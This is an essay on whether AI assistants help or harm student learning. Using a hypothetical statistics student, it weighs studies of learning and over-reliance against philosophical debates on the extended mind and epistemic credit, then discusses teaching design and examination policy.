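Liu and colleagues asked the people in their second fractions experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the final problems alone. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. The other 12% said they hadn't used the assistant at all, and they solved 89%. They had practised without help, just as the comparison group had, yet scored 12 points higher, so they were probably more able or more determined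 from the start. The people who asked for hints may have been too, so these results don't show that hints are safe and answers are harmful. All the groups had similar scores on the opening test, but it had only three easy problems.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the programmers who had AI into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
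|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

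The groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the table is better for suggesting ideas than for testing them. It does cast doubt on the rule that students must always try first. The two highest scorers let the assistant write the code, but then asked about it until they understood. Someone who looked only at the code would have found it hard to tell them from the people who had the assistant write everything.

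The lowest scorers sent between five and 15 messages and took longer than anyone else. On the scale in *Distributed learning*, their repeated exchanges would count as closer integration than a single request for an answer, yet they scored lower than the people who handed the work to the assistant. A student can evidently work closely with an assistant and still learn almost nothing about the task.

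The effect on learning also depends on which tasks the student hands over. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and the gap between the two groups' quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. It was smallest on questions about reading code, which both groups had done. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, expect people to lose or fail to develop the particular skills they offload, while basic abilities such as working memory may be more resistant. If Lena only has the assistant calculate t, she will probably get worse at that calculation, but if she also has it choose the test, she gives up practice in the main skill her course is meant to teach.

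Cash and colleagues also mention preliminary evidence that people who use AI for feedback, or study its work as a model to imitate, can do better later without it. In both cases, people still do the task themselves at some point.

Prior knowledge seems to offer limited protection. Programmers who had AI scored lower on average at every level of experience, though only four of the 52 programmers had less than four years' experience. Cash and colleagues describe a study of doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before an AI detection tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, when they had the tool for some cases but not others, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The comparison wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the fall. If the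 tool did cause it, the tool weakened a skill that trained doctors already had, whereas the Turkish pupils may only have failed to gain one.

### What happened with calculators

Teachers had similar fears about calculators. In a mid-1970s survey by the magazine *Mathematics Teacher*, 72% of respondents opposed giving them to seventh graders, and critics warned that they would become a crutch. Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, note a lack of evidence that relying on calculators made students worse at arithmetic. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that calculators did no harm.

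Kelly and Burkell give reasons why letting students use calculators may have been a worthwhile trade-off. Students usually learn basic arithmetic before they are allowed to use a calculator for it. The calculator then does a routine part of a larger problem, which leaves more time for the parts that need thought.

They think satellite navigation is a more worrying precedent. It takes over most of the work of finding the way, and new drivers may start using it before they have learned to manage without it. A review they cite found that people who rely on it more know their surroundings less well and rate their own sense of direction lower. The influence probably runs both ways, since people who navigate badly have more reason to use it.

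An AI assistant can act like a calculator, as when it divides 1.3 by 0.632 for Lena. It is closer to satellite navigation when it decides what kind of problem she has and completes the analysis. Kelly and Burkell add that it can take over the critical and creative thinking that education is most meant to develop.

Bastani and colleagues draw two further contrasts between ChatGPT and a calculator. ChatGPT covers a much wider range of intellectual work, and it often gets things wrong. The second contrast has weakened, because an assistant of late 2026 would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics than the one they tested. That improvement also strengthens the first contrast, because the assistant can decide what to calculate, which Lena has to do herself when she uses a calculator.

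### Does a drop in performance prove harm?

Defenders of the extended mind thesis can accept these figures and still question what they show. As Clark and Chalmers pointed out, any system does worse when it loses a working part. If Otto gets lost without his notebook, nobody concludes that the notebook was bad for him. Lena's score would fall when her tutor closed the assistant even if the assistant had done her no harm. Supporters of the embedded view would also expect her score to fall, because she would have lost a useful aid.

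This reply is right about the drop. In the Turkish trial, the size of the drop was a poor guide to whether the assistant had harmed pupils' learning. Pupils with the tutoring version went from 65% in practice to 32% in the exam, the largest fall in the trial, yet they did as well in the exam as pupils who had never had AI. Those with the plain chatbot fell only from 42% to 27%, but they did worse than the pupils without AI.

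Comparison with people who never had the assistant is a better guide. In an invented example, Lena scored 40% on a statistics test in October. In December she scored 90% on a similar test with the assistant and 55% without it, while comparable students who practised without AI went from 40% to 70%.

Drop when the assistant is closed: 90 − 55 = 35 points

Gap from students who never had it: 70 − 55 = 15 points

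The first figure measures how much the assistant adds to her work on the day, and the second measures how much less she has learned by using it. She has improved by 15 points since October, but the other students have improved by 30. Otto's notebook would probably pass this test, because his memory was already failing and there is little reason to think he would remember more if he had never owned a notebook.

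A defender might object that the comparison still favours the person-solo. Lena scores 90% with the assistant, against the other students' 70%, and if she will always have it, what she can do without it shouldn't matter. Part of the answer is that she won't always have it, since she takes closed tests without it. But the objection has some force for skills she will only ever need at a desk with the assistant open.

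This defense has much less force when using the assistant makes people worse at noticing its errors. Missed errors lower the performance of Lena and the assistant together, so a defender can't blame the drop on the assistant's removal. Shen and Tamkin's result is troubling for this reason. The programmers who had used AI trailed the others most in debugging, the skill they would need to check what AI wrote for them.

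*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study in which people judged whether claims were true over several sessions. AI help immediately made their judgements more accurate. However, their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from session to session, and their accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined over the weeks. The paper concludes that researchers must measure immediate correction, performance on new claims and change over time separately. A tutor who saw only that Lena corrected an answer after the assistant's advice would know little about whether she could spot the next mistake.

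If students fall behind people who never had the assistant, or miss errors they would otherwise have caught, that is evidence of harm to their learning.

### Measuring one student

The comparison is harder to apply to Lena herself, because nobody can observe how she would have done if she had never used the assistant. Her classmates are an imperfect substitute because nearly all British undergraduates use generative AI for assessed work, and the few who don't may be unusual in other ways, like the participants who ignored the assistant in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

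Records of how Lena uses the assistant aren't enough to show what she has learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use reveal the abilities people already have much more readily than the formation of new ones. Lena's own opinion may not help much either. The Turkish pupils who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutoring version wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Shen and Tamkin's programmers judged their learning more accurately, as those who worked without AI reported learning more and had in fact done so.

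Her tutor could instead compare Lena with herself. They might divide the term's topics at random, so that she practises half of them with the assistant and half without, then test her on all of them a few weeks later with the assistant closed. Suppose she answers 12 of 20 questions correctly on the topics she practised with it and 15 of 20 on the others (invented figures again). The gap is 15 percentage points, but its standard error is also about 15:

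√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.146

That gap could easily be luck. If the percentages stayed the same, she would have to answer about 80 questions in each half for the difference to reach the usual 0.05 significance level, and even then some topics might have suited her better than others.

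## Deciding whose knowledge it is

A closed test counts right answers, including any a student gets by luck. Suppose Lena has forgotten her rules and picks the t-test for one question because it is the only test she can name. She gets the mark, but it would be odd to say that she knew the answer. Palermos, in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, discusses a similar case from another philosopher, John Greco. A student in a mathematics test picks a correct method on a whim and could just as easily have picked a wrong one. The method is reliable, yet the student doesn't seem to know the answer it gives.

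According to virtue epistemology, a family of theories about knowledge, people know something only if they got it right in good part through their own ability. Clark (2015) compares this to darts in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*. We admire a player who keeps hitting the bull's-eye, but we stop if we learn that the darts steer themselves.

Philosophers disagree about how large the person's part must be. Clark discusses two versions of the requirement from Duncan Pritchard. The strong version requires success to be mainly due to the person's ability, while the weak version requires only that ability contribute significantly. Pritchard prefers the weak version because of cases like Jenny's. She gets off a train in an unfamiliar town and asks the first person she meets for directions. The local deserves most of the credit when she finds her way. But Jenny wouldn't have asked an obvious tourist or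 believed an obviously false answer, and in a town where people are honest, that seems enough for her to know where to go.

By the weak standard, Lena can learn from the assistant that a t-test suits her plant data, much as Jenny learns which way to go. Lena then knows which test to use this time, but she may be no better at choosing the next one.

### What the student has to contribute

People know many things only because they have instruments. In *Belief-Forming Processes, Extended*, Palermos points out that this is a problem for virtue epistemology, which ties knowledge to the knower's own abilities, because a telescope is not obviously part of an astronomer's abilities. The extended mind thesis offers a solution by allowing the telescope to become part of those abilities.

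A reliable instrument isn't enough for knowledge. In one of Pritchard's examples, a man called Temp reads a broken thermometer while a hidden helper adjusts the room's temperature to match it. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are always true, but he doesn't know the temperature. In Clark's version, the helper takes Wednesdays off. Temp notices that his projects fail on Wednesdays and stops trusting the thermometer on those days. Clark thinks Temp now meets the weak requirement.

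Palermos's own condition is similar. Using the tool must be a habit, and it must fit in with the rest of the person's thinking well enough for them to notice when the tool becomes unreliable. People who meet this condition and want to believe the truth can trust the tool without being able to say why it works, as long as they have no reason to doubt it. *Distributed learning* gives the example of someone who relies on a watch and can tell when it has gone wrong.

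Lena has to decide which jobs to give an AI assistant, know roughly where it tends to fail, and notice when it has failed. If she would believe a wrong explanation of p, such as "there is a 95.3% chance that the fertiliser works", as readily as a correct one, she has a weaker claim to know what p means, even when the assistant explains it correctly.

The standard shouldn't be too strict, since Jenny would also have believed wrong directions if they had sounded plausible. She can rely on most locals to know their own streets. Lena relies on the assistant in the same way, but she may know less about how often it is right on a particular topic.

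Ben Kotzee, whose work *Distributed learning* discusses, thinks schools should teach responsible use of technology. He suggests that teachers take apart a practice that has become automatic and show students the steps that made it automatic. Lena's tutor could ask her to go back over a calculation she now hands to the assistant and explain what each line does.

This advice again raises the conflict between checking a tool and counting it as part of the mind. Pritchard thinks Otto deserves credit for what his notebook tells him partly because he deliberately started using it when his memory began to fail. Clark replies that he and Chalmers left that detail out on purpose, because people don't usually manage their own memory as if it were equipment. But if Otto never monitors the notebook, he seems to deserve no credit for being right, so it looks as if the notebook can either be part of his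 mind or give him knowledge, but not both.

Clark's solution is that the brain constantly and unconsciously estimates how reliable its sources are. He imagines a second Temp who stops paying attention to the thermometer on Wednesdays without realising it. Otto's brain could monitor his notebook's reliability in the same way, so he could both know the address and have an extended mind.

This works less well for an AI assistant. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, so any unconscious monitoring had failed to warn them. A bad thermometer soon spoils Temp's projects, but a bad explanation of p may do no visible harm until an exam. Lena will often have to check the assistant's answers deliberately, and on Clark's account, while she is checking, the assistant looks more like outside equipment.

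### Sharing the credit for a t-test

If Lena asks for the answer and copies it, she deserves at most the kind of credit Jenny does. She chose a source that is usually right, and she may have checked the value of t with a rough estimate. She deserves no credit for choosing the test or interpreting the result.

If she does the exercise first and asks for a check, most of the credit for a correct solution is hers, and the assistant only gives her more reason to trust her work. When she made a mistake with the standard error earlier, her conclusion was correct only by luck, because the mistake didn't matter with these figures. She deserves credit for that conclusion if she works out what went wrong, but much less if the assistant rewrites the faulty line for her.

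Hints are harder to judge. In *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, Wheeler discusses Krist Vaesen's example of Sissi, who inspects airport baggage. Her new scanner occasionally displays a false image of a weapon to keep her alert. One day she spots a real gun that she would probably have missed with the old scanner, although her own abilities haven't changed. Vaesen concludes that she knows the gun is there but that the credit belongs to the scanner or whoever installed it. Wheeler replies that if the scanner is part of Sissi's cognitive system, the credit belongs to Sissi as extended by the scanner. If it isn't, the case shows at most that people can sometimes know things without deserving credit. He expects such cases to be unusual, because people's own skills normally adapt to their tools.

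A hint can work like the scanner. Lena may be able to tell independent groups from paired ones but not think to do so until the assistant asks how the groups are related. She deserves credit for the answer, as Sissi surely does for recognising a gun, but not for thinking of the question.

### Tools that complement and tools that substitute

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) use a simpler distinction, taken from earlier work by Fasoli, to sort such cases. A complementary artifact helps with something a person could do without it, as pencil and paper help with arithmetic. A substitutive artifact does the work itself, as satellite navigation does for a driver who pays no attention to the route. The same device can be either. Satellite navigation is complementary for a tourist who has studied a map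 and uses the device only to confirm a detail. Likewise, a chatbot is substitutive when it writes a student's text and complementary when it suggests ideas for a text she then writes herself.

They worry that generative AI tends to substitute because it produces finished content, and that all the credit for what the student appears to know may therefore be due to the AI. They cite a survey of American college students by Wang and colleagues in which over half said they simply asked a chatbot to solve a problem, and 38% said they copied and pasted the problem. The survey shows that students often use AI as a substitute, but it does not show how often they then study the solution.

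Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias accept the extended mind thesis and think both kinds of artifact can extend the mind. They complain that philosophers mostly discuss extensions that help people. In their view, a chatbot could be part of a student's mind and still make her a passive learner.

They describe three uses that they think keep the learner active. The first is feedback. Guo and colleagues built a system in which one AI agent comments on a science student's written answer and a second agent reviews the comments. Compared with a single agent, the pair reduced excessive praise by 14.17% and the tendency to read too much into an answer by 20.21%. These figures measure the quality of the feedback, not what students learned.

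Their second use is assistive technology. Image generators can help people who cannot form mental pictures to understand visual concepts, and a system called VIAssist describes photographs to people with impaired vision and tells them how to retake a poor one. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias compare such tools with Otto's notebook and call them complementary. But the notebook does what Otto's memory no longer can, so by Fasoli's definition it looks more like a substitute. This substitution seems harmless because nobody is trying to teach Otto to remember addresses.

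The third is gamification, the use of game elements in learning. Karaton, a set of games for students with dyslexia, detects which letters a student confuses, such as b and d, and creates new games to practise them. Its developers reported that reading improved at least as much as with traditional methods. They published this in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so it is weak evidence about a current AI assistant. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias themselves cite a review that found only four papers from 2019 to 2024 explicitly linking gamification with generative AI.

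Now suppose Lena has two small, skewed samples and asks the assistant which tests might suit them, with a reason for and against each. She reads the list and chooses a test herself. This resembles the brainstorming that Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias call complementary. But her course is meant to teach her how to choose a test, and most of that skill is knowing the candidates and the reasons for and against each. For a biology student writing a report on plant growth, the same list would help with only a small part of the task.

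The two students could type the same request, get the same reply and use it in the same way. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias say that we must judge the tool and its use together. A teacher also has to consider what the exercise is for, because an assistant can complement one skill while substituting for another.

### Knowing that and understanding why

Lena can know that 0.047 is not the chance that the fertiliser is useless because a reliable source told her so. To understand why, she has to see how p depends on the assumption that the fertiliser has no effect. She could then deal with a new case. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 fertilisers worked, and only 64% of the results below 0.05 came from ones that did. If 50 of the 100 worked and the test still detected 80% of them, the figures would be:

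Results below 0.05 from fertilisers that work: 0.80 × 50 = 40

Results below 0.05 from fertilisers that don't: 0.05 × 50 = 2.5

Share from fertilisers that work: 40 / 42.5 ≈ 94%

A student who has only memorised the warning about p-values can't explain why the share rises from 64% to 94% even though the cut-off stays at 0.05.

In *Epistemic Virtue and the Epistemology of Education*, Pritchard argues that education may start by helping pupils get things right but should go on to develop their agency as thinkers. He therefore considers understanding, rather than knowledge, its ultimate goal. This explains how Lena can know something from the assistant, as Jenny knows the way, and still lack the understanding her course is meant to develop.

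This doesn't mean Lena must do everything in her head. Pritchard, in *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education*, describes a pupil who first learns what adding and multiplying involve and then uses a calculator for harder sums. Teachers often compare their support to scaffolding that they later take down. Pritchard points out that when builders finish a bridge, they remove the scaffolding but the bridge stays. In his example, the calculator is part of the bridge, and the scaffolding is the way the teacher introduces it. Lena could similarly learn what a standard error is before she has the assistant calculate it.

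Palermos (2015), in *Active externalism, virtue reliabilism and scientific knowledge*, argues that a research team can be a group agent with collective knowledge. That makes it easier to believe that a student and an assistant could jointly know something, but it is harder to believe that they could jointly understand it. Suppose the tutor asks how the analysis would change if the plants had grown in pairs, and Lena types in the question and reads out a correct reply that she can't follow. The pair has produced an explanation, but Lena only passed on messages, and the assistant could have explained it equally well to the tutor directly.

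The idea is more plausible if Lena sees why pairing matters and the assistant works out consequences that would take her hours to calculate. But this depends on her already understanding a good deal. *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, a conference talk, predicts that AI will become part of students' extended thinking, but similarly argues that they can't hand over the character traits that make someone a good thinker.

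### Overrating what one knows

Students have been poor judges of how much they understand since long before AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Rozenblit and Keil in which people were sure they knew how everyday things such as bicycles and zips worked, then lost confidence when they had to explain them in detail.

Search engines can add to the confusion. Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, reports eight experiments with 1,917 participants. In one of them, according to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, participants saw 50 familiar questions and 20 new ones, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the Internet. Those who had used Google made more mistakes than those who had used Wikipedia, and more often credited their own memory with something they had found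 online. Ward attributes such errors to how seamless the connection to the Internet is. An assistant that puts the answer straight into a conversation might have a stronger effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes more recent experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, who gave people reasoning tasks from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With a language model, participants scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Normally the weakest performers overrate themselves most, but with AI this difference shrank or disappeared. Participants were judging their joint performance with the AI, so the result doesn't show how well they thought they would do alone.

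*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compares how three ways of using a language model affect learning and self-knowledge. The researchers based the system's design on interviews with 16 students. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains. Future-self explanations took more mental effort, but led students to judge their own understanding most accurately. A tutor who wants both benefits may therefore need more than one kind of exercise.

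Researchers have seldom measured this kind of accuracy. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, a review of 60 studies, found only one that measured it, and that study used a diagnostic system rather than generative AI.

### When a student is wrong to say "I know this"

Ward treats people as mistaken when they count the Internet's knowledge as their own. But Otto counts what is in his notebook as his own knowledge, and Clark and Chalmers think he is right. Anyone who agrees with Clark and Chalmers has to explain what the Google users did wrong.

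Wheeler considers experiments by Sparrow and colleagues in which people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to delete the statements remembered more of them than those who expected it to save them, whether or not the researchers had asked them to remember. In a further study, people who hadn't memorised a fact tended to remember where it was stored. Wheeler shows that whether such people know the fact or only how to find it depends on whether a theory counts the computer as part of their mind or only as an aid.

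He then turns to Seneca's story of Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman with a terrible memory who bought slaves, had them memorise poetry and believed that he knew whatever they knew. Wheeler thinks Sabinus was right that people deserve credit for what their own cognitive resources achieve, but wrong about what makes a resource theirs. It has to work with the rest of their thinking in the right way. Paying for it is not enough, so a subscription doesn't make the assistant's knowledge of statistics Lena's.

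Without a limit like this, a student with an assistant would count as knowing nearly everything. *Varieties of Cognitive Integration* (2019) calls this worry an "untoward explosion of knowledge". Wheeler's limit also gives defenders an answer about the Google users. Someone who looked up a fact a minute ago has no settled habit of relying on that page and hadn't accepted its contents before, so the page doesn't play the same role for them as the notebook does for Otto.

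The limit doesn't exclude everything a teacher would want it to. Wheeler discusses Kenneth Aizawa's example of Otis, who skips his chemistry classes, copies the textbook onto small cards and secretly uses them in an exam. When his tutor catches him, Otis argues that the cards are part of his mind, so he knew the material. Aizawa agrees with the tutor, who fails Otis for not using the abilities the exam was testing. Wheeler replies that the cards are too new to be part of Otis's mind, but that he might have a case if he had relied on them for long enough. Wheeler's reply is consistent, but a teacher can accept it and still say that the exam was meant to test something other than the use of cards.

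Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias's argument has a related gap. They say that a student whose chatbot writes her text didn't write it, yet they allow that the chatbot may be part of her mind. They don't explain why, if it is, she doesn't get credit for what it wrote. The weak requirement may provide an answer, as long as it applies to what she does herself. Even if the chatbot is part of a larger system that includes her, she deserves credit only if her own choices and checks contributed significantly to getting the text right.

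Defenders of the extended mind can also distinguish what a student knows with an aid from what she can do without it. Otto doesn't claim that he could find the museum if he lost his notebook. If Lena says she knows all 12 rules on her list, she may be right on the extended view and wrong on the embedded view. But she is wrong on both views if she says she could apply all 12 in a closed test when she can recall only nine.

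### Who answers for the mistakes

Credit for success and responsibility for errors do not always go together. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a person extended by an AI tool, such as a taxi driver who depends on a navigation app, from a group made up of a person and an AI. If Lena's assistant extends her as the app extends the driver, its mistakes are hers, just as a slip of memory would be.

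If the assistant is more like a second thinker, Lena still decided to rely on its work and hand it in. How much blame she deserves depends partly on what she could have done about the error. Telakivi and colleagues hold that responsibility requires control and accept that an honest mistake can be an excuse. Lena is more to blame for a miscopied mean that she could have checked against the exercise sheet than for a subtle error that nobody had taught her to recognise. Even if she has an excuse for the subtle error, she doesn't get credit for the answer, and she still has to correct it once her tutor points it out.

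## Deciding what to teach and how to examine it

If nobody taught Lena to recognise a subtle error, her course is partly to blame for it. Her tutor can plan a better course by making four decisions in order: which abilities it should produce, which of them students need without the assistant, when the assistant's help should end, and how to examine the result. The examination comes last because whether to ban AI from it depends on the first three decisions.

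### Naming the ability

"Can do a t-test" is too vague to teach or examine. It might mean choosing the test, calculating t, explaining p or finding the mistake in someone else's analysis. It also leaves open whether Lena has to do this alone or with her assistant. Wheeler (2011), in *Thinking Beyond the Brain*, separates two questions. Examiners usually ask what they are testing for, such as basic arithmetic or advanced reasoning. Someone who accepts the extended mind thesis will also ask what is being tested, which could be the brain alone or the person together with her tools.

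A tutor cannot decide what to teach from a theory of the mind alone. *Distributed learning*, by Richard Heersmink and Simon Knight, accepts that minds extend but treats what students should learn as partly a question of values. Even if people could leave all arithmetic to a device, a school might still value mental arithmetic. Schools want pupils to know particular things for the sake of their jobs, their place in a culture or their moral development.

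Heersmink and Knight also describe a kind of knowledge that courses easily leave out, which is knowing what tools are available, how reliable they are and why. They note that textbooks and subject tests concentrate on facts. Lena could pass such a test without showing that she knows when to distrust her assistant.

### What has to stay in the head

A tutor might want students to be able to do something without an AI assistant because they need that ability to check the assistant's answers, to work when the assistant is unavailable or to learn something later. The ability may also be worth having in itself.

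Lena has good reason to understand what p means, because she needs to when checking results. Otherwise she can't catch the mistaken claim that there is a 95.3% chance that the fertiliser works. Heersmink and Knight cite Neil Levy's similar point that calculators and spellcheckers make mistakes, so being able to work without them is part of intelligence. But checking a result often takes less knowledge than producing it. Lena can reject a t of 0.46 with a rough estimate, even if she can't calculate t to two decimal places. Memory isn't always safer than a tool, either. Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023), in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, point out that pilots and surgeons who read through checklists are less likely to make mistakes than colleagues who trust their memories.

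The assistant's absence is a weaker reason for teaching most of Lena's course. The tutor can't cite the closed test, because the university chose to close it, and so has to find occasions outside the university when graduates need statistics and have no assistant. A psychologist answering a colleague's question in a meeting may face this every week, while a researcher analysing data at a desk may seldom do so.

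Later knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, which is a reason to lengthen the list of things students should be able to do unaided. In *The extended hollowed mind*, Klein and Klein (2025) use "hollowed mind" for a state of dependency in which easy answers let people routinely skip the effort that deep learning takes. Their argument starts from working memory, which can handle only a few new items at once. As people learn, they combine items into schemas, larger structures in long-term memory that they can then treat as single items. If Lena has mastered the standard error, it takes up one place in her working memory when she meets analysis of variance, a method for comparing several groups. A student who still has to think about each part of the standard error has less room for the new method.

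When an AI assistant gives Lena a polished answer, she skips the effort that builds the schema. She can't easily make up for this just before an examination, because the brain takes weeks, months or years to move memories into stable long-term storage.

Klein and Klein think the problem reinforces itself. In brain-imaging studies of reasoning, a region that detects conflict became more active even when people gave the tempting wrong answer, so their brains had apparently registered the conflict even though they didn't act on it. Klein and Klein infer that a fluent AI reply may set off only a weak warning, and that a novice lacks the knowledge to act on it. The novice therefore doesn't examine the reply and gains none of the knowledge that would help with the next one. Klein and Klein use this cycle to explain why AI may make beginners dependent but amplify what experts can do.

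The limits of working memory are well established, but extending them from reasoning problems to AI replies is an inference, and Klein and Klein accept that there is little long-term evidence about generative AI. They consider cognitive offloading often rational when a person hands over a procedure or the search for a fact, but they worry about handing over reasoning that brings many things together. By that standard, Lena can hand over calculating t more safely than choosing the test or interpreting the result.

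Van de Mosselaer argues that the struggle to learn has value in itself. At her trial lecture, one prospective student asked whether the class would be useless in a few years, when ChatGPT could do all the critical thinking. Others wondered why education should be harder than it needs to be. She compares education to a game, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A marathon runner, for example, wants to reach the finish line but would gain nothing by taking a taxi there.

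The comparison with games explains why someone might enjoy working out a t-test by hand. But it is a poor reason to make everyone do it, because Suits's definition requires the attempt to be voluntary, and Lena has to pass statistics to get her psychology degree. Van de Mosselaer recognises this problem and wants teachers to help first-year students find value in the struggle. A tutor can encourage that in class, but needs one of the other reasons to justify a compulsory exam.

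### Preparing students who will always have AI

All this assumes that what students can do alone will still matter. Hernández-Orallo, in *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age*, warns against planning education around tasks that AI can't yet do, because AI may take over those tasks sooner than expected and a generation will then have learned skills that nobody needs. He asks readers to imagine instead that AI has every human skill, and to work backwards from there.

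In that future, he argues, people will mostly work as parts of teams of humans and machines. He concludes that schools should move away from the traditional aim of teaching fully autonomous skills, and that examiners should judge what each person contributes to the teams they will belong to. He admits that this makes individuals very hard to assess. He also thinks some skills will still be useful, especially to people who want to understand and influence their world.

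This is a strong objection to teaching a skill only because AI is bad at it, or because Lena might one day be without a connection. It could eventually weaken the case for checking too, if assistants become so reliable that a human check adds nothing. But it does little to weaken the argument about later knowledge. However good her assistant is, Lena needs to know some statistics herself to understand a claim about a new drug, and she can't influence a decision she doesn't understand. So Hernández-Orallo gives the tutor reasons to shorten the list of unaided abilities, though not to drop it, and to add practice in working with AI.

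### Help that ends and help that stays

If Lena must eventually choose a test alone, the assistant has to stop helping her choose, but it can keep helping her calculate t permanently. These cases match two kinds of scaffolding that Heersmink and Knight take from Pritchard. One is a crutch, which the teacher takes away once the student can manage without it. The other helps create a permanent new ability that includes the technology, as in Pritchard's example of the bridge. Arabic numerals are of the second kind, since teachers don't plan to take them away. Heersmink and Knight quote Clark and Robert Wilson, who point out that people can do much more with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones.

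When students will eventually have to work without the assistant, they should usually attempt a problem first, then get a hint, and then see the answer. Lena chooses a statistical test and writes down her reason before she opens the assistant. If she is stuck, the assistant prompts her to consider whether the groups are related. She sees the full answer only after a second try, and a week later she gets a new problem to solve without the assistant. The tutor might allow three hints per exercise in October, one in November and none in December. The answer can also come first, as it did for the two top-scoring programmers, if the student has to make sense of it and later manage without it.

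When the assistant will remain available, the tutor can work through the calculation once by hand, with small numbers, and let the assistant do it after that. Lena spends the time she saves judging whether the results are plausible.

One set of choices for her course might look like this:

| Ability | Wanted of | Main reason | Help from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a test for a simple design | Lena alone | Later courses build on it | Hints, ending in December |
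| Explain what p means | Lena alone | She needs it to check replies | Explanations after her own attempt, ending in December |
| Calculate t and p | Lena with the assistant | The work is routine | Permanent, after one calculation by hand |
| Find the errors in an analysis | Lena alone | She needs it to check replies | None until she has finished looking |
| Analyse a large data set | Lena with the assistant | She will probably work this way later | Permanent |

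Slower tools can be better for learning. Heersmink and Knight cite Mueller and Oppenheimer's finding that students taking notes on laptops tended to copy lectures word for word. Writing by hand is too slow for that, so students have to put the ideas into their own words. Heersmink and Knight recommend a mixture of paper and digital tools. Van de Mosselaer describes a student who made his own mixture by taking extensive notes in her lectures, then adding paragraphs in another colour under the heading "From ChatGPT". Many of these went beyond the course, and he came to her with curious and critical questions about the material.

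Heersmink and Knight also want schools to teach students how to use such tools well, instead of leaving them to pick up bad habits by trial and error. They give the example of Michael Lynch, who asked Google what happened to the dinosaurs and got a creationist answer at the top of the page. They would teach intellectual virtues, such as carefulness and open-mindedness, in three steps proposed by Heather Battaly. The teacher explains a virtue, gives examples of people who have it and lets students practise it. Lena's tutor could explain carefulness, show the class how a statistician checks an AI's analysis, and then hand out another analysis with errors for students to find. Heersmink and Knight would start in primary school because good habits take time to form. The proposal is sensible, but they offer no evidence that students who practise a virtue in class keep using it at home.

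### Technology in the examination hall

Wheeler argues for allowing more technology in examinations by looking for a good reason to keep it out. Examiners already allow pen and paper, which let candidates solve problems they couldn't solve in their heads, so they can't easily exclude other technology on the grounds that education is about unaided mental performance. That reason would follow the example of swimming, whose governing body declared that the sport is essentially about the athlete's physical performance and later, after the 2009 World Championships, banned body-length swimsuits that improved buoyancy.

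Another possible reason is that a standard calculator is the same for everyone, whereas a candidate's own phone holds material she has arranged for herself. Wheeler thinks that, on the extended mind thesis, this difference counts in favour of allowing the phone, because the better a tool fits one person, the stronger the case for counting it as part of her mind, and "surely we want to allow that into the examination hall".

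He concedes that people whose minds sometimes extend into tools can also think without them, and that examiners may sometimes want to test what he calls the naked brain. In that case, he says, they should ban the technology. He asks only that they be clear about why they want to test it, since he thinks finding the right information at the right moment is now arguably more important than remembering it.

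Wheeler argued in 2011 for testing people together with their tools. A candidate with a smartphone then still had to find the right page and work out what to do with it, but a candidate with an AI assistant can paste in the question. If the assistant would get the same mark without the candidate, the examination tests only the assistant, so Wheeler's argument now holds only for examinations in which the candidate affects the result.

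Heersmink and Knight say an examiner can let students use a resource as a crutch while they learn to manage without it, treat the resource as part of what the student knows, or deliberately take it away. They compare taking it away to knocking down a bridge and watching how people try to cross. They think examiners concentrate too much on unaided brains, and they saw a promising alternative in Denmark.

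### What Denmark allowed and what it allows now

Denmark tried giving upper secondary students internet access in their examinations, then extended the practice. Heersmink and Knight report that candidates could open most websites, except those that let them communicate with one another. In mathematics, they could look up formulae and check their results on calculation sites. In Danish, they might have to interpret political speeches, documentaries and film clips. Candidates still had to know which formula or historical figure to look for. Heersmink and Knight didn't count it as extended thinking when candidates merely looked up something they had failed to learn.

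A chatbot greatly reduces the need to know what to look for. In May 2023, the Danish education minister appointed an expert group to recommend how to organise examinations so that students couldn't cheat with ChatGPT and other digital aids (Børne- og Undervisningsministeriet, 2024).

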